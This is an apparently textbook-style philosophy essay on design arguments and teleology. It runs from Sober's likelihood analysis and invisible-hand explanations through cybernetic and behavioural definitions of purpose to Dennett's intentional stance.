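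Natural selection removes the main reason for thinking that adaptations require a designer, though it doesn't show that there is no designer. A fish with a flatter lens would see a blur and catch less food, so we should expect round lenses from selection as well as from a competent designer. Hunt thinks the design argument has nevertheless remained popular because people experience living things as having purposes, without inferring it, and quotes Francis Crick's warning that biologists must constantly keep in mind that what they see has evolved.

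### Comparing likelihoods

The philosopher Elliott Sober restated the design argument in a way that avoids the worry about weak analogies. On his version, evidence $E$ favours hypothesis $H_1$ over hypothesis $H_2$ if and only if

$$P(E \mid H_1) > P(E \mid H_2).$$

The argument compares the likelihoods of two hypotheses, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A working watch is far more probable if a watchmaker made it than if bits of metal fell together by chance, and the argument for a watchmaker rests entirely on that difference. The argument about eyes likewise compares two explanations of eyes, so it doesn't depend on whether eyes resemble watches.

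A hypothesis can have a high likelihood, meaning that the evidence is what we would expect if it were true, and still be improbable. In Sober's example, someone hears a rumbling in the attic and supposes that gremlins are bowling up there. If they were, we would expect a rumbling, so the likelihood is high, but nobody should believe in the gremlins. Likelihoods determine how much the evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis, but we also need to know how probable the hypothesis was before we had the evidence.

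Sober's own objection to the design argument is about where the likelihood of a designer comes from. We can say that a watchmaker would probably produce something like a watch because we know independently what people want and what they can make. To say how probable the human eye is if a designer made it, we would need to know the designer's aims and abilities. In symbols, for a designer $D$ who might have any of several aims $g$,

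$$P(E \mid D) = \sum_g P(E \mid D, g)\,P(g \mid D).$$

We cannot work out the left-hand side without independent information about how probable each aim is. If we just assume that the designer wanted eyes exactly like ours, since that is what we find, then any evidence would support a designer, because we could make the same assumption about whatever we found.

The objection also applies to some of Darwin's defenders. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres lie in front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot that octopuses don't have. The common argument that no sensible designer would have built our eyes this way also assumes that we know what a designer would want. It is safer to say that natural selection can only modify what is already there, and so might well leave such a flaw behind.

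Does Sober's requirement rule out too much? Paley said it made no difference whether the maker was human or another species, and an astronomer who picked up the first thousand prime numbers by radio would surely be right to suspect that somebody sent them. She would be assuming some things about the senders, such as that they know arithmetic and want us to notice them. These assumptions are weak, but she can defend them without using the signal. The less we know about an agent, the vaguer the likelihood becomes, and there is probably no sharp point at which it disappears.

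In their review of William Dembski's *The Design Inference* (1998), Fitelson, Stephens and Sober agree with Paley that we sometimes have an excellent reason to postulate an intelligent designer. They object to Dembski's procedure, in which an investigator rules out regular natural processes, then rules out chance, and accepts design because nothing else is left. The procedure doesn't require the investigator to work out what a designer would be likely to produce. It also depends on the investigator having thought of every natural process that might be responsible.

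### The explanation that nobody considered

A hiker in the far north finds stones lying in a neat ring, a few metres across. People who lived in tents left rings like this, because they weighted the edges with stones. The hiker considers two explanations. Either somebody laid the ring, or the stones just happen to lie that way. Hardly anyone has ever lived here, so she gives the first a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.99. A ring has a probability of 0.8 if somebody was at work and 0.02 if it was chance. (All of these numbers are invented.)

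Then she remembers that frost can arrange stones in rings, because ground that freezes and thaws year after year pushes stones away from the finer soil. Each stone moves only because of the ice and soil next to it. She gives frost a prior probability of 0.10, which leaves 0.89 for chance. A ring is as probable if frost moved the stones as it is if somebody laid them.

| Explanations considered | Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of a ring | Product | Probability given the ring (rounded) |
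| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Somebody | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0080 | 0.29 |
| Two | Chance | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.0198 | 0.71 |
| Three | Somebody | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0080 | 0.08 |
| Three | Frost | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.0800 | 0.76 |
| Three | Chance | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.0178 | 0.17 |

If the hiker considers only chance and a person as explanations, the ring raises the probability that somebody was there from 1 per cent to about 29 per cent. If she also considers frost, the ring raises it to only about 8 per cent. She has learned nothing new about the stones, and a ring is still forty times as probable if somebody laid the stones as it is by chance, but leaving out frost had made her evidence look much stronger than it was.

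She should next look for evidence that would distinguish frost from people. Frost tends to make many rings on level ground and to stretch them into stripes on slopes. Campers leave charcoal, and perhaps a gap for the door.

She can set aside some prior probability for explanations she hasn't thought of, but she cannot say how probable a ring would be under an explanation without knowing what it is. So the figure of 8 per cent is also provisional. Before Darwin, a careful person who compared design only with chance could reasonably have found Paley's argument convincing.

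### Patterns that nobody aimed at

Like frost, some social patterns look designed although nobody designed them. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) uses the title phrase, taken from Adam Smith, for explanations of how a pattern that seems to require conscious design can arise from the actions of people who have no such pattern in mind. His best-known example is the state. People make agreements to protect one another, firms start selling protection, and one firm comes to dominate until it amounts to a minimal state, though nobody need have intended to create one.

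Nozick describes two kinds of process. A filter removes whatever does not fit a pattern. The old houses in a town may all be solid, for example, because the flimsy ones have fallen down, and it would be a mistake to infer that builders used to take more care. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings and so changes its neighbours' surroundings, until the adjustments add up to a pattern.

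The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, is an example of equilibrium. In one version, people of two kinds live in a row, and each wants at least half of their nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition, and the others shift along to make room. Schelling counted several neighbours on each side, but the model also works with eight people who care only about the people immediately to their left and right. In this smaller version, the row starts out perfectly mixed, and people take turns in their original order from left to right, moving only if they are dissatisfied when their turn comes.

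| Move | What happens | The row afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Nobody has a neighbour of the same kind | X O X O X O X O |
| 1 | The X at the left end moves past one O | O X X O X O X O |
| 2 | The O now at the left end moves past two Xs | X X O O X O X O |
| 3 | The X between two Os moves right, past one O | X X O O O X X O |
| 4 | The O at the right end moves past two Xs | X X O O O O X X |

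Everyone is now satisfied, so nobody moves again. Each person wanted half of their neighbours to be of the same kind, and on average three quarters are. They would all have been satisfied in a row of alternating pairs too, but someone who saw only the last row might infer that the Os wanted a district of their own, or that an official had put them there. In Schelling's more famous version, which uses pennies and dimes on a board with empty squares, mild preferences can also produce sharply divided neighbourhoods.

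Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise without anyone wanting it, but it does not show how segregation arose in Chicago. American cities also had contracts that barred owners from selling to Black buyers, and federal officials who steered mortgage insurance away from Black neighbourhoods. Explaining a real city by Schelling's model alone would again leave out a rival explanation, in this case the actions that people planned.

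In 1978 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished two forms of invisible-hand explanation. The "aggregate" form explains how many separate acts produce a pattern, and the "functional-evolutionary" form explains why a pattern lasts by what it does. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, objects that no single form of explanation can do everything she wanted the aggregate form to do. Curren divides those tasks between "genetic" explanations, which roughly describe how a thing actually came about, and "systematic-dispositional" explanations, which roughly describe what a system of that sort tends to produce. Schelling's row of Xs and Os is an example of the second kind.

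### Conspiracies, real and imagined

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper criticized what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that powerful people must have wanted and arranged events such as wars, unemployment and shortages. He compared this view to Homer's account of the Trojan War, in which the gods plotted what happened, and thought that sinister groups had since taken the gods' place in such explanations. Popper replied that most of what happens in society is an unintended result of what people do. For example, someone who urgently wants to buy a house in a certain district does not want prices there to rise, but helps push them up by entering the market.

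Popper accepted that people conspire but thought they seldom get what they planned. The philosopher Charles Pigden objects that hardly anyone believes the theory Popper attacked, because it explains everything that happens in society by conspiracy, and that refuting it does not discredit a claim about a particular plot. Pigden seems right. Popper's argument is a reason to lower the prior probability of a successful plot, but we still have to judge each case on its evidence.

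Sometimes a pattern that looks unplanned does have a purposeful cause. In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment submitted sealed bids for contracts, and the lowest bid came from different companies at different times, much as it would if they were competing. The companies had agreed whose turn it was to win, for some products by a timetable known as the "phases of the moon". Nozick would call this a hidden-hand explanation, in which events that look accidental or unrelated turn out to result from design. It easily meets Sober's requirement, because companies were known to want high prices and managers were known to be able to meet in hotels, and investigators found people who testified about the meetings.

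The two kinds of explanation can also apply to the same pattern. Nozick sketches how a ruling class might form because rich parents send their children to the same schools, the children marry one another, and they later hire people whose manners they recognize. Nobody needs to aim at creating a ruling class, but once it exists, its members may deliberately work to preserve it. He also imagines a government that gives poor families vouchers for hours of help. Whoever helps them receives the vouchers and can spend them on help from someone else. The people exchanging help might see no overall pattern, even though officials set up the incentives to produce one. So it matters whether someone is explaining how a pattern began or why it persists, and a person who takes no part in the pattern may still have set the rules that produce it.

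### Purposes that explain nothing

Attributing a purpose to something can fail to explain its behaviour even when the attribution isn't false. Hume has Philo mock the followers of Aristotle for saying that bread nourishes by its "nutritive faculty", which Philo thought only disguised their ignorance. Molière had made the same joke a century earlier in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a candidate for a medical degree delights his examiners by saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

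An explanation that cites a purpose can be empty. Suppose a hiker finds a ring of stones and says that a spirit of the moor wanted it there. She would have explained a square of stones the same way. If her only evidence of what the spirit wanted is the ring, and the spirit's wishes give her no reason to expect anything else, then she has only described the ring again.

Both conditions matter. The ring may be the only sign that anyone ever camped in the valley, so the hiker knows of the campers' purpose only from the pattern it explains. But if a tent stood there, she would expect charcoal under the moss, and she can dig for it. Finding charcoal would give the explanation independent support that it lacked at first.

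Even the claim that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue has some content. It places the cause in the opium rather than in the warm bed or the patient's faith in doctors, and it would be wrong if chalk worked as well. In the early nineteenth century, the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner looked for the substance in opium that causes sleep and isolated morphine. The candidate's mistake was to treat the dormitive virtue as an explanation when it only indicated where to look for one.

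Even if nobody can confirm a purpose, attributing it may be defensible because it can guide research. Wattles (2006), in *Teleology Past and Present*, traces this idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that some ideas can guide a discipline even though nobody can prove them. Kant thought scientists must look for mechanical explanations of living things as far as they can, but that human minds cannot make sense of organisms without the concept of purpose.

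William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood is the usual example. According to the chemist Robert Boyle, Harvey told him that the valves in the veins had set him thinking. They let blood flow towards the heart but not away from it, and Harvey thought it unlikely that nature had put in so many valves without a design. If they were there to keep the blood moving in one direction, the blood had to be getting back into the veins somehow. He tied bands around people's arms and watched where the veins swelled.

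The idea of a purpose behind the valves clearly helped Harvey, and it was not empty, because it led to predictions that could have failed. But those predictions came from what the valves were for. Harvey could have tied the same bands and expected the same swelling without supposing that anyone had wanted the blood to return to the heart.

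## Can purpose be defined by behaviour alone?

Harvey's predictions did not depend on anyone having wanted the blood to return to the heart. Some scientists and philosophers have hoped to define purpose itself without mentioning wants. The best-known attempt is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and some intended state.

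### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues first separate an object from its surroundings. Its output is any change it produces in those surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes it. They study how output relates to input and ignore what the object is made of, so they can ask the same questions about a torpedo, a cat and a person. They then sort behaviour by a series of questions, asking each one only if the answer to the previous one was yes.

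| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active | Passive, such as a thrown ball or a soaring bird |
| Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful, such as a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless, such as the running of a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Teleological, such as the same torpedo | Non-teleological, such as a snake's strike at a frog |
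| Does it anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, such as a cat heading off a mouse | Non-predictive, such as an amoeba following a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. A clock has no goal in this sense because its hands are not moving towards any particular final position, even though its maker had a purpose.

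"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defends the phrase by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order. The paper concludes that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. This defence is odd because what happens in a nervous system when someone decides to drink is inside the object, and the paper's method does not examine the inside of objects.

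"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" restricts the word "teleological" to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A sound-guided torpedo turns because of the sound reaching it now, so no later event has to cause an earlier one. The paper is less clear about whether all purposeful behaviour needs feedback. According to the paper, it may be considered to, but the paper also counts a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, though the strike is over too quickly for the snake to correct it. Perhaps the feedback requirement means only that the snake has to see the frog first.

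### The exchange with Richard Taylor

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then an object that stays still while others move around it is behaving. Rosenblueth and colleagues had not defined "correlation", so Taylor used its ordinary meaning, on which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that meaning, a rock that rolls into a ditch has reached a goal, since it ends up in a definite relation to the ditch. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly relying on human purposes.

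In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor objected to most of their essay, and complained that he had not said what he took purpose to be. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* uses as an epigraph. They then asked whether we would have to analyse the car's behaviour differently if sensors and mechanical controls were steering it instead of a driver.

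They also separated a machine's goal from its designer's. Tugby reports that they thought a complex weapon might persistently pursue targets nobody had meant it to attack. They also seem to have accepted some very simple things as purposeful, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943 they had used the roulette wheel as their example of a machine built to have no purpose, so they apparently thought a small weight near the rim was enough to make it purposeful.

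Taylor answered that behaviour is purposeful only if the thing behaving desires some future state of affairs and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to know their purposes.

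The car example shows less than Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted. An engineer could describe the steering in the same way in both cases, but the answer to who wanted the man on the road dead would differ. Taylor's account also has a problem. He allows beliefs and desires to be tacit, so he needs a reason for saying that a torpedo has none. Replying that it is only a machine would assume what he has to show.

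### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers tried to make the behavioural definition more exact. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 all relied on two features, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to stop it reaching the goal. Braithwaite emphasised the range of surrounding conditions in which a system can reach its goal.

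Nagel's main example was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When an animal drinks, its kidneys take water out of the blood faster and its muscles release less into it. When it sweats, its kidneys remove water more slowly and its muscles release more.

Nagel's definition generalizes from this. It describes each relevant part of a system in a state $G$ by a variable, such as the rate at which the kidneys remove water. A primary variation is a change in one variable that would take the system out of $G$ if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards $G$ if the other variables then change so as to keep it in $G$ or bring it back. The more primary variations it can make up for, the more directively organized it is.

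This definition doesn't mention wants, so Nagel could apply it to kidneys and engines as well as to people. He thought that an explanation by goals differs from an ordinary causal explanation only in emphasising the end of a process rather than the conditions that started it.

### A heater and a marble

Suppose a heater measures the temperature of a room once a minute and gives out enough heat to close half the gap between that temperature and 20 degrees. If $x_n$ is the temperature after $n$ minutes, then

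$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - x_n).$$

A room that starts at 12 degrees warms to 16, 18, 19 and then 19.5. If someone briefly opens a window and the temperature falls to 14, the next reading is 17. This is negative feedback, because the size of the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees controls a change that makes the gap smaller.

Feedback doesn't guarantee success. If we replace the half with a number $k$, each step multiplies the gap by $1-k$. Now suppose each number is the direction a machine points, in degrees, and a light is at 20 degrees.

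| Step | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 2.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 | 47 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 19.5 | −20.5 |

With $k = 1.5$ the machine swings past the light each time but settles down. With $k = 2.5$ each correction leaves a larger error than the one it was meant to fix. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar problem in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

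Now suppose a marble is in a shallow bowl of thick oil, with a ruler across the top whose 20-centimetre mark is above the bowl's lowest point. The marble is released at 12. The oil stops it from swinging, and it slows down as the slope flattens out. In a bowl of the right shape, it covers half the remaining distance in each equal interval, so readings taken at that interval are 12, 16, 18, 19 and 19.5. If someone pushes it back to 14, the next reading is 17.

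The marble satisfies the same equation as the heater. It can start from anywhere in the bowl, and it returns if disturbed, so its behaviour is plastic and persistent. It also fails in the same way. If a window stays open and the room loses 1 degree a minute, the temperature gets stuck at 18, because the heater makes up half of the 2-degree gap each minute, which only replaces the loss. Tilting the bowl slightly can leave the marble stuck at 18 too. But hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal, so what does the heater have that the marble lacks?

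The source of a movement's energy doesn't seem to determine whether the movement is purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues could call the marble's movement passive because its energy came from the hand that lifted it. But their scheme also classes a soaring bird as passive, and a vulture soaring in search of a carcass surely has a goal.

Nagel proposed instead that the variables controlling the behaviour must be independent of one another. He had in mind the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines, which has two weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two depend on each other only because of how the parts are connected. The marble has no such connection to remove, because the laws of motion alone seem to fix the force that pulls it back.

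Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that smashing the bowl disconnects the marble. The force on the marble then no longer balances whatever pushes it away, so the balance did depend on how someone had put the system together. He tries several versions of Nagel's condition and finds that none works. If a goal needs two independent forces to restore it, a pendulum with a steel bob hanging above a magnet has a goal. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the blood no longer has a goal, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring complexity doesn't help either, because a pendulum on a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge is complex but still has no goal.

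A better distinction may be that the heater has a sensor. The sensor can give a false reading of the room's temperature, as a thermostat's strip does when somebody holds a candle under it, whereas the marble has no part that could give a false reading of its position. This does separate the two, but a record of the temperature would not reveal it, and an experimenter would need to know where the sensor was.

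It may also be too broad. In one of the Earth's climate feedback loops, warmth speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and so cools the planet over hundreds of thousands of years. A volcano can disturb the carbon dioxide level without first changing the temperature, much as the candle disturbs the strip, yet few people would say the climate has a goal.

Tugby thinks the rock cycle may well be goal-directed, and he is inclined to accept systems that are plastic and persistent only to a low degree. Nagel worried that nearly every process would then count as goal-directed, making the word useless. That doesn't follow, because everything has some temperature and thermometers are still useful. Bedau's better objection is that a faulty system would acquire the wrong goal. A broken thermostat that reliably kept the room at 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its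 goal, and so would not be broken in any sense.

### The salmon whose stream has dried up

A salmon swims home to spawn in the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up. It seems obvious that the salmon was heading for the stream. Yet the stream cannot send it signals, and no route leads there. So if purposeful behaviour requires feedback from the goal, or a goal that the animal can reach in several ways, then reaching the stream was not the salmon's purpose.

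The natural reply is that the salmon would have entered the stream if there had been water in it. Nagel sometimes wrote this way about the kidneys, describing what they would have done if the blood had held more or less water. Tugby tests the reply on the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. We might say that the dog's goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But suppose the door opens and the dog stays inside because it feels the freezing air. This test would then imply that the dog's goal was to stay in the cave even while it was pawing at the door.

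We could add the condition that the dog doesn't change its goal when the door opens, but then we would be using goals to define goals. Adding "in ideal conditions" is hardly better, since we couldn't tell which conditions were ideal without knowing what the dog was after. Tugby also asks what makes it true that the dog would leave. If the answer is that it wants to get out, then the want explains what the dog would do, and the definition gets the order of explanation backwards.

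The philosopher Fred Adams suggested that the feedback comes from a representation of the goal inside the system. In a thermostat, this might be the position of the dial, which is there even if the room never warms up. His suggestion also explains the salmon example, provided that the salmon has a similar internal representation of its goal. But it no longer defines purpose by behaviour alone, and Tugby doubts that a thermostat represents anything except to the people who read it.

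### Several goals reached together

Another problem is that the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. A salmon that reaches its stream also reaches fresh water, shallow water and, if it is a Pacific salmon, the place where it will die within weeks. Its behaviour is about as plastic and persistent with respect to its death as with respect to the stream. Okasha counts this failure to identify a unique goal among the main reasons for thinking that behavioural definitions have failed, and formal work on inferring goals from choices has made the problem more precise.

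An experimenter can make some progress by separating things that normally go together, as in Wright's imagined case of lamps shining on plankton. In the 1970s, Arthur Hasler and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin exposed young coho salmon to a synthetic chemical and released them into Lake Michigan. When the fish were ready to spawn, the researchers put the same chemical into a stream, and most of the fish they recovered had gone there. So the fish were not simply heading for the place where they had grown up.

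But this result suggests that the salmon's goal is a smell. The same method would show that a heater's goal is a certain sensor reading. Whenever an experimenter separates what a system detects from what it normally achieves, the system follows what it detects. Anyone who still says that the salmon is looking for its stream, and that the experimenters deceived it, needs something besides its movements to justify the word "deceived".

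### Must a goal do some good?

Bedau thinks the marble's behaviour lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor on a steam engine is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anything. He uses "good for" to mean serving the interests of something that can be better or worse off, regardless of what anyone else thinks. That includes a plant but not the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs water to keep going.

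Bedau supports this with cases in which the marble's behaviour stays the same but gains value. If an animal keeps its balance using an organ built like a marble in a bowl, the marble rolls exactly as before, but it now belongs to a system with a goal. The same is true when a surveyor uses a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. Size and complexity can't explain the difference, he argues, because a solar system with many moons and comets can also contain a simple part that settles into equilibrium, and it has no goals.

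This example may not support his point. The animal already had the goal of staying upright, and the surveyor already had the goal of testing the surface. The marble gains a function, which need not be a goal it pursues. So the example supports a link between value and function better than one between value and goals.

There are also goals that do no good. Some people set out to ruin themselves, and a moth circling a lamp gets nothing from it. Bedau allows for the first case in a note, saying it may be enough that a suitable person believed or intended the result to be of value. He offers value only as a rough necessary condition. The moth is a harder case, unless we say that its behaviour has no goal or that the behaviour once did moths some good.

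Bedau also has to explain why plants have interests and whirlpools do not. The obvious answer, that a plant is organized towards staying alive, already attributes a goal to it. He replies that two ideas can help explain each other even if neither is more basic. That seems fair, though it won't satisfy anyone who hoped, as Nagel did, to explain goals in terms that do not presuppose them.

### Guidance from a surrounding field

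To supplement behaviour in defining purpose, Bedau looks to what the behaviour is good for, while McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, look to what surrounds the thing that behaves. On their "field theory", a goal-directed thing moves or changes inside a larger structure that guides it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that spreads out from a ship. The torpedo can get back on course because the sound is there wherever it strays, which accounts for persistence. It can also start from many places because it can pick up the sound from anywhere within range, which accounts for plasticity.

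Some fields are very large, and others are tiny. A dung beetle has to roll its ball away from the dung pile before other beetles steal it, and at night it uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line. In an early fruit fly embryo, cells release molecules that form gradients along the whole body, and these gradients determine where the segments, head and limbs develop. McShea and Babcock argue that the genes in one cell could not do this alone, because nothing in the cell indicates its position in the embryo.

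This account explains well how a small thing with little information can stay on course, but it explains less about which course is the goal. If an engineer reversed the connections in a torpedo's steering, the same sound would guide it away from the ship. The beetle's ancestors might equally have used the stars to walk in circles. Something inside the torpedo or the beetle determines which course it follows, and McShea and Babcock agree that internal mechanisms are part of the explanation. Their account also does not obviously exclude the marble, since a larger structure around the marble directs it back from wherever it strays.

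### Tugby's powers

Tugby thinks that having a goal consists in having certain powers, and that patterns of behaviour are only evidence of it. Powers, in his view, are real properties that a thing has now, each directed at an outcome even if that outcome never occurs. Salt that never gets wet still has the power to dissolve. When something activates a power, either the outcome follows at once or a process begins that would lead to it if nothing interfered. An electron's charge is a power too, but Tugby speaks of goals only when the powers belong to an organized system and are plastic and persistent.

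On this view, a dry stream is one of the things that can interfere. The salmon's power also explains why it would have entered the stream if there had been water, which Nagel's account left unexplained. To explain how a power can be directed at something that never happens, Tugby says that it is directed at a type of outcome, and that types exist even if they never have instances. Some defenders of powers reject this part of the view, and one can accept the rest without it.

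Explaining a system's goal by its powers may be only another appeal to a dormitive virtue. It does locate the goal in the system as it is now, so goals can go unfulfilled. But it gives little help in deciding between rival goals. Tugby considers a doctor who is able both to heal people and to murder them. He says that the power at work in her is the power to heal, because she is benevolent, and that she would acquire an immediate power to murder only if her character changed. But calling her benevolent already says something about what she aims at, so her powers seem to identify her goal only if we already know something about her goals.

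### Representation or projection

Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything important in common, it is internal rather than behavioural. He points out that plenty of human action is neither plastic nor persistent. Someone who took up the cello and quit a week later, at the first difficulty, still had a goal. We count her behaviour as goal-directed because she had the goal in mind, not because it resembled a process like the regulation of water in the blood.

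That leaves him two options. Either every goal-directed process depends on an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the process, or we project purpose onto these processes, which share only their tendency to remind us of someone pursuing an aim. He prefers representations, which need not be conscious, to Mayr's evolved programs, partly because cognitive scientists need representations anyway.

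The heater and the marble show what such a state might be. If someone turns the heater's dial to 22, the room warms to 22 degrees, whatever the temperature of the dial. Sliding the bowl along the ruler can also make the marble settle at 22, but only because the bowl's lowest point is now there. Nothing in the bowl represents a position other than the marble's current one. A dial can also have the wrong numbers on it, so it makes sense to say that a system can be faulty.

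It is much less clear that representations are present in all the cases philosophers wanted to include. Some animals seem to compare their situation with an inner standard, but Okasha says not all goal-directed animal behaviour works this way. For a tadpole to qualify, its genes would have to represent a frog, which is controversial. Even Nagel's main example is uncertain. The blood system qualifies if some part of the animal holds a standard for the water in its blood and compares the blood with it, but not if 90 per cent is only the level at which water happens to enter and leave the blood at the same rate. In that case, the system is in this respect closer to the marble than to the heater.

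Okasha thinks that if representations turn out to identify the wrong class of processes, we should stop treating that class as a natural kind. We could still say that some of its members have goals. A salmon that remembers its stream might have a goal in the full sense and a tadpole only an as-if purpose, even if tadpoles turned into frogs more reliably than salmon got home.

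## What is the intentional stance, and how does it predict behaviour?

Okasha's two options, representation and projection, both concern what would make it true that a thing has a purpose. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett started with prediction instead. He used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

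### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose someone is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move. Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, she would predict the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. She could in principle trace the energy through every circuit until the machine printed its reply, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. People therefore mostly use this stance on computers when something has gone wrong, such as when the machine won't reply because nobody has plugged it in.

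From the design stance, she ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that its parts work as designed. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions and work out the reply. The parts might be transistors, multipliers and dividers, or components that generate strategies and test their consequences. Her prediction will be wrong if the machine breaks down.

From the intentional stance, she also assumes that the design is good. She works out the most rational move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. Her prediction can fail even if nothing has broken, because the program may play badly in some positions.

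Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did best to treat them like intelligent human players. He noticed that this method is limited, because someone who plays worse than the computer may be unable to find its best move. Against a program that beats everyone, a player can be confident that she will lose but much less confident about how. The stance still narrows down the moves she should expect. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

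### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

*True Believers* gives the procedure in order:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that the thing will do it.

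We can attribute beliefs to a thing without looking inside it. Dennett's rule is to assume that it believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. We don't assume that someone in a crowded room has worked out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, even though she could, because she probably doesn't care. The basic desires we attribute to people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.

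In Dennett's 1971 example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. Since it can see both, it ought to believe they are there, and it ought to want to eat and to avoid danger. Going right serves both desires, so we predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about how mice behave in mazes or how this one was trained.

The prediction also assumes that the mouse can reason from the belief "there is a cat to the left" to not going left. We could say that it also believes "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left", or that it merely follows a rule that takes it from the first belief to the action. Dennett thinks we are free to choose either description, because both give the same prediction.

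If the mouse goes left, we will probably suppose at first that it didn't see the cat or that it cared more about something else, rather than that it is irrational. We give up the assumption of rationality and go back to the design stance only when such adjustments become too cumbersome.

Dennett used two further cases to argue against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour from stimuli and responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and poke its nose into empty air, but we expect it to take a fifth step.

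Suppose someone trains a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, and then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make lines of equal length look unequal. We expect him to choose the line that looks longer, although the illusion would not affect him if the training had tied his response to actual length. Dennett reports no experiment in either case and relies on readers sharing his expectations, which most will. Negative feedback could account for the fifth step, but to predict what the man will do, we also need to distinguish how long the lines are from how long he takes them to be.

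### A practical choice, and why it works

Dennett made two claims in 1971 that he later had to qualify. The first is that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how somebody is trying to predict or explain what it does. The second is that adopting the stance is a pragmatic decision, "not intrinsically right or wrong". Someone playing against a computer can refuse to take the intentional stance, though she would then lose. She can also, without contradicting herself, take the intentional stance when she plays against the computer, the design stance when she improves its program and the physical stance when she repairs it.

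Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs. His definition requires only that we can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, and someone doing so would make the same calculation if she called them "belief-analogues". So far, the stance commits her only to treating the computer as if it had purposes.

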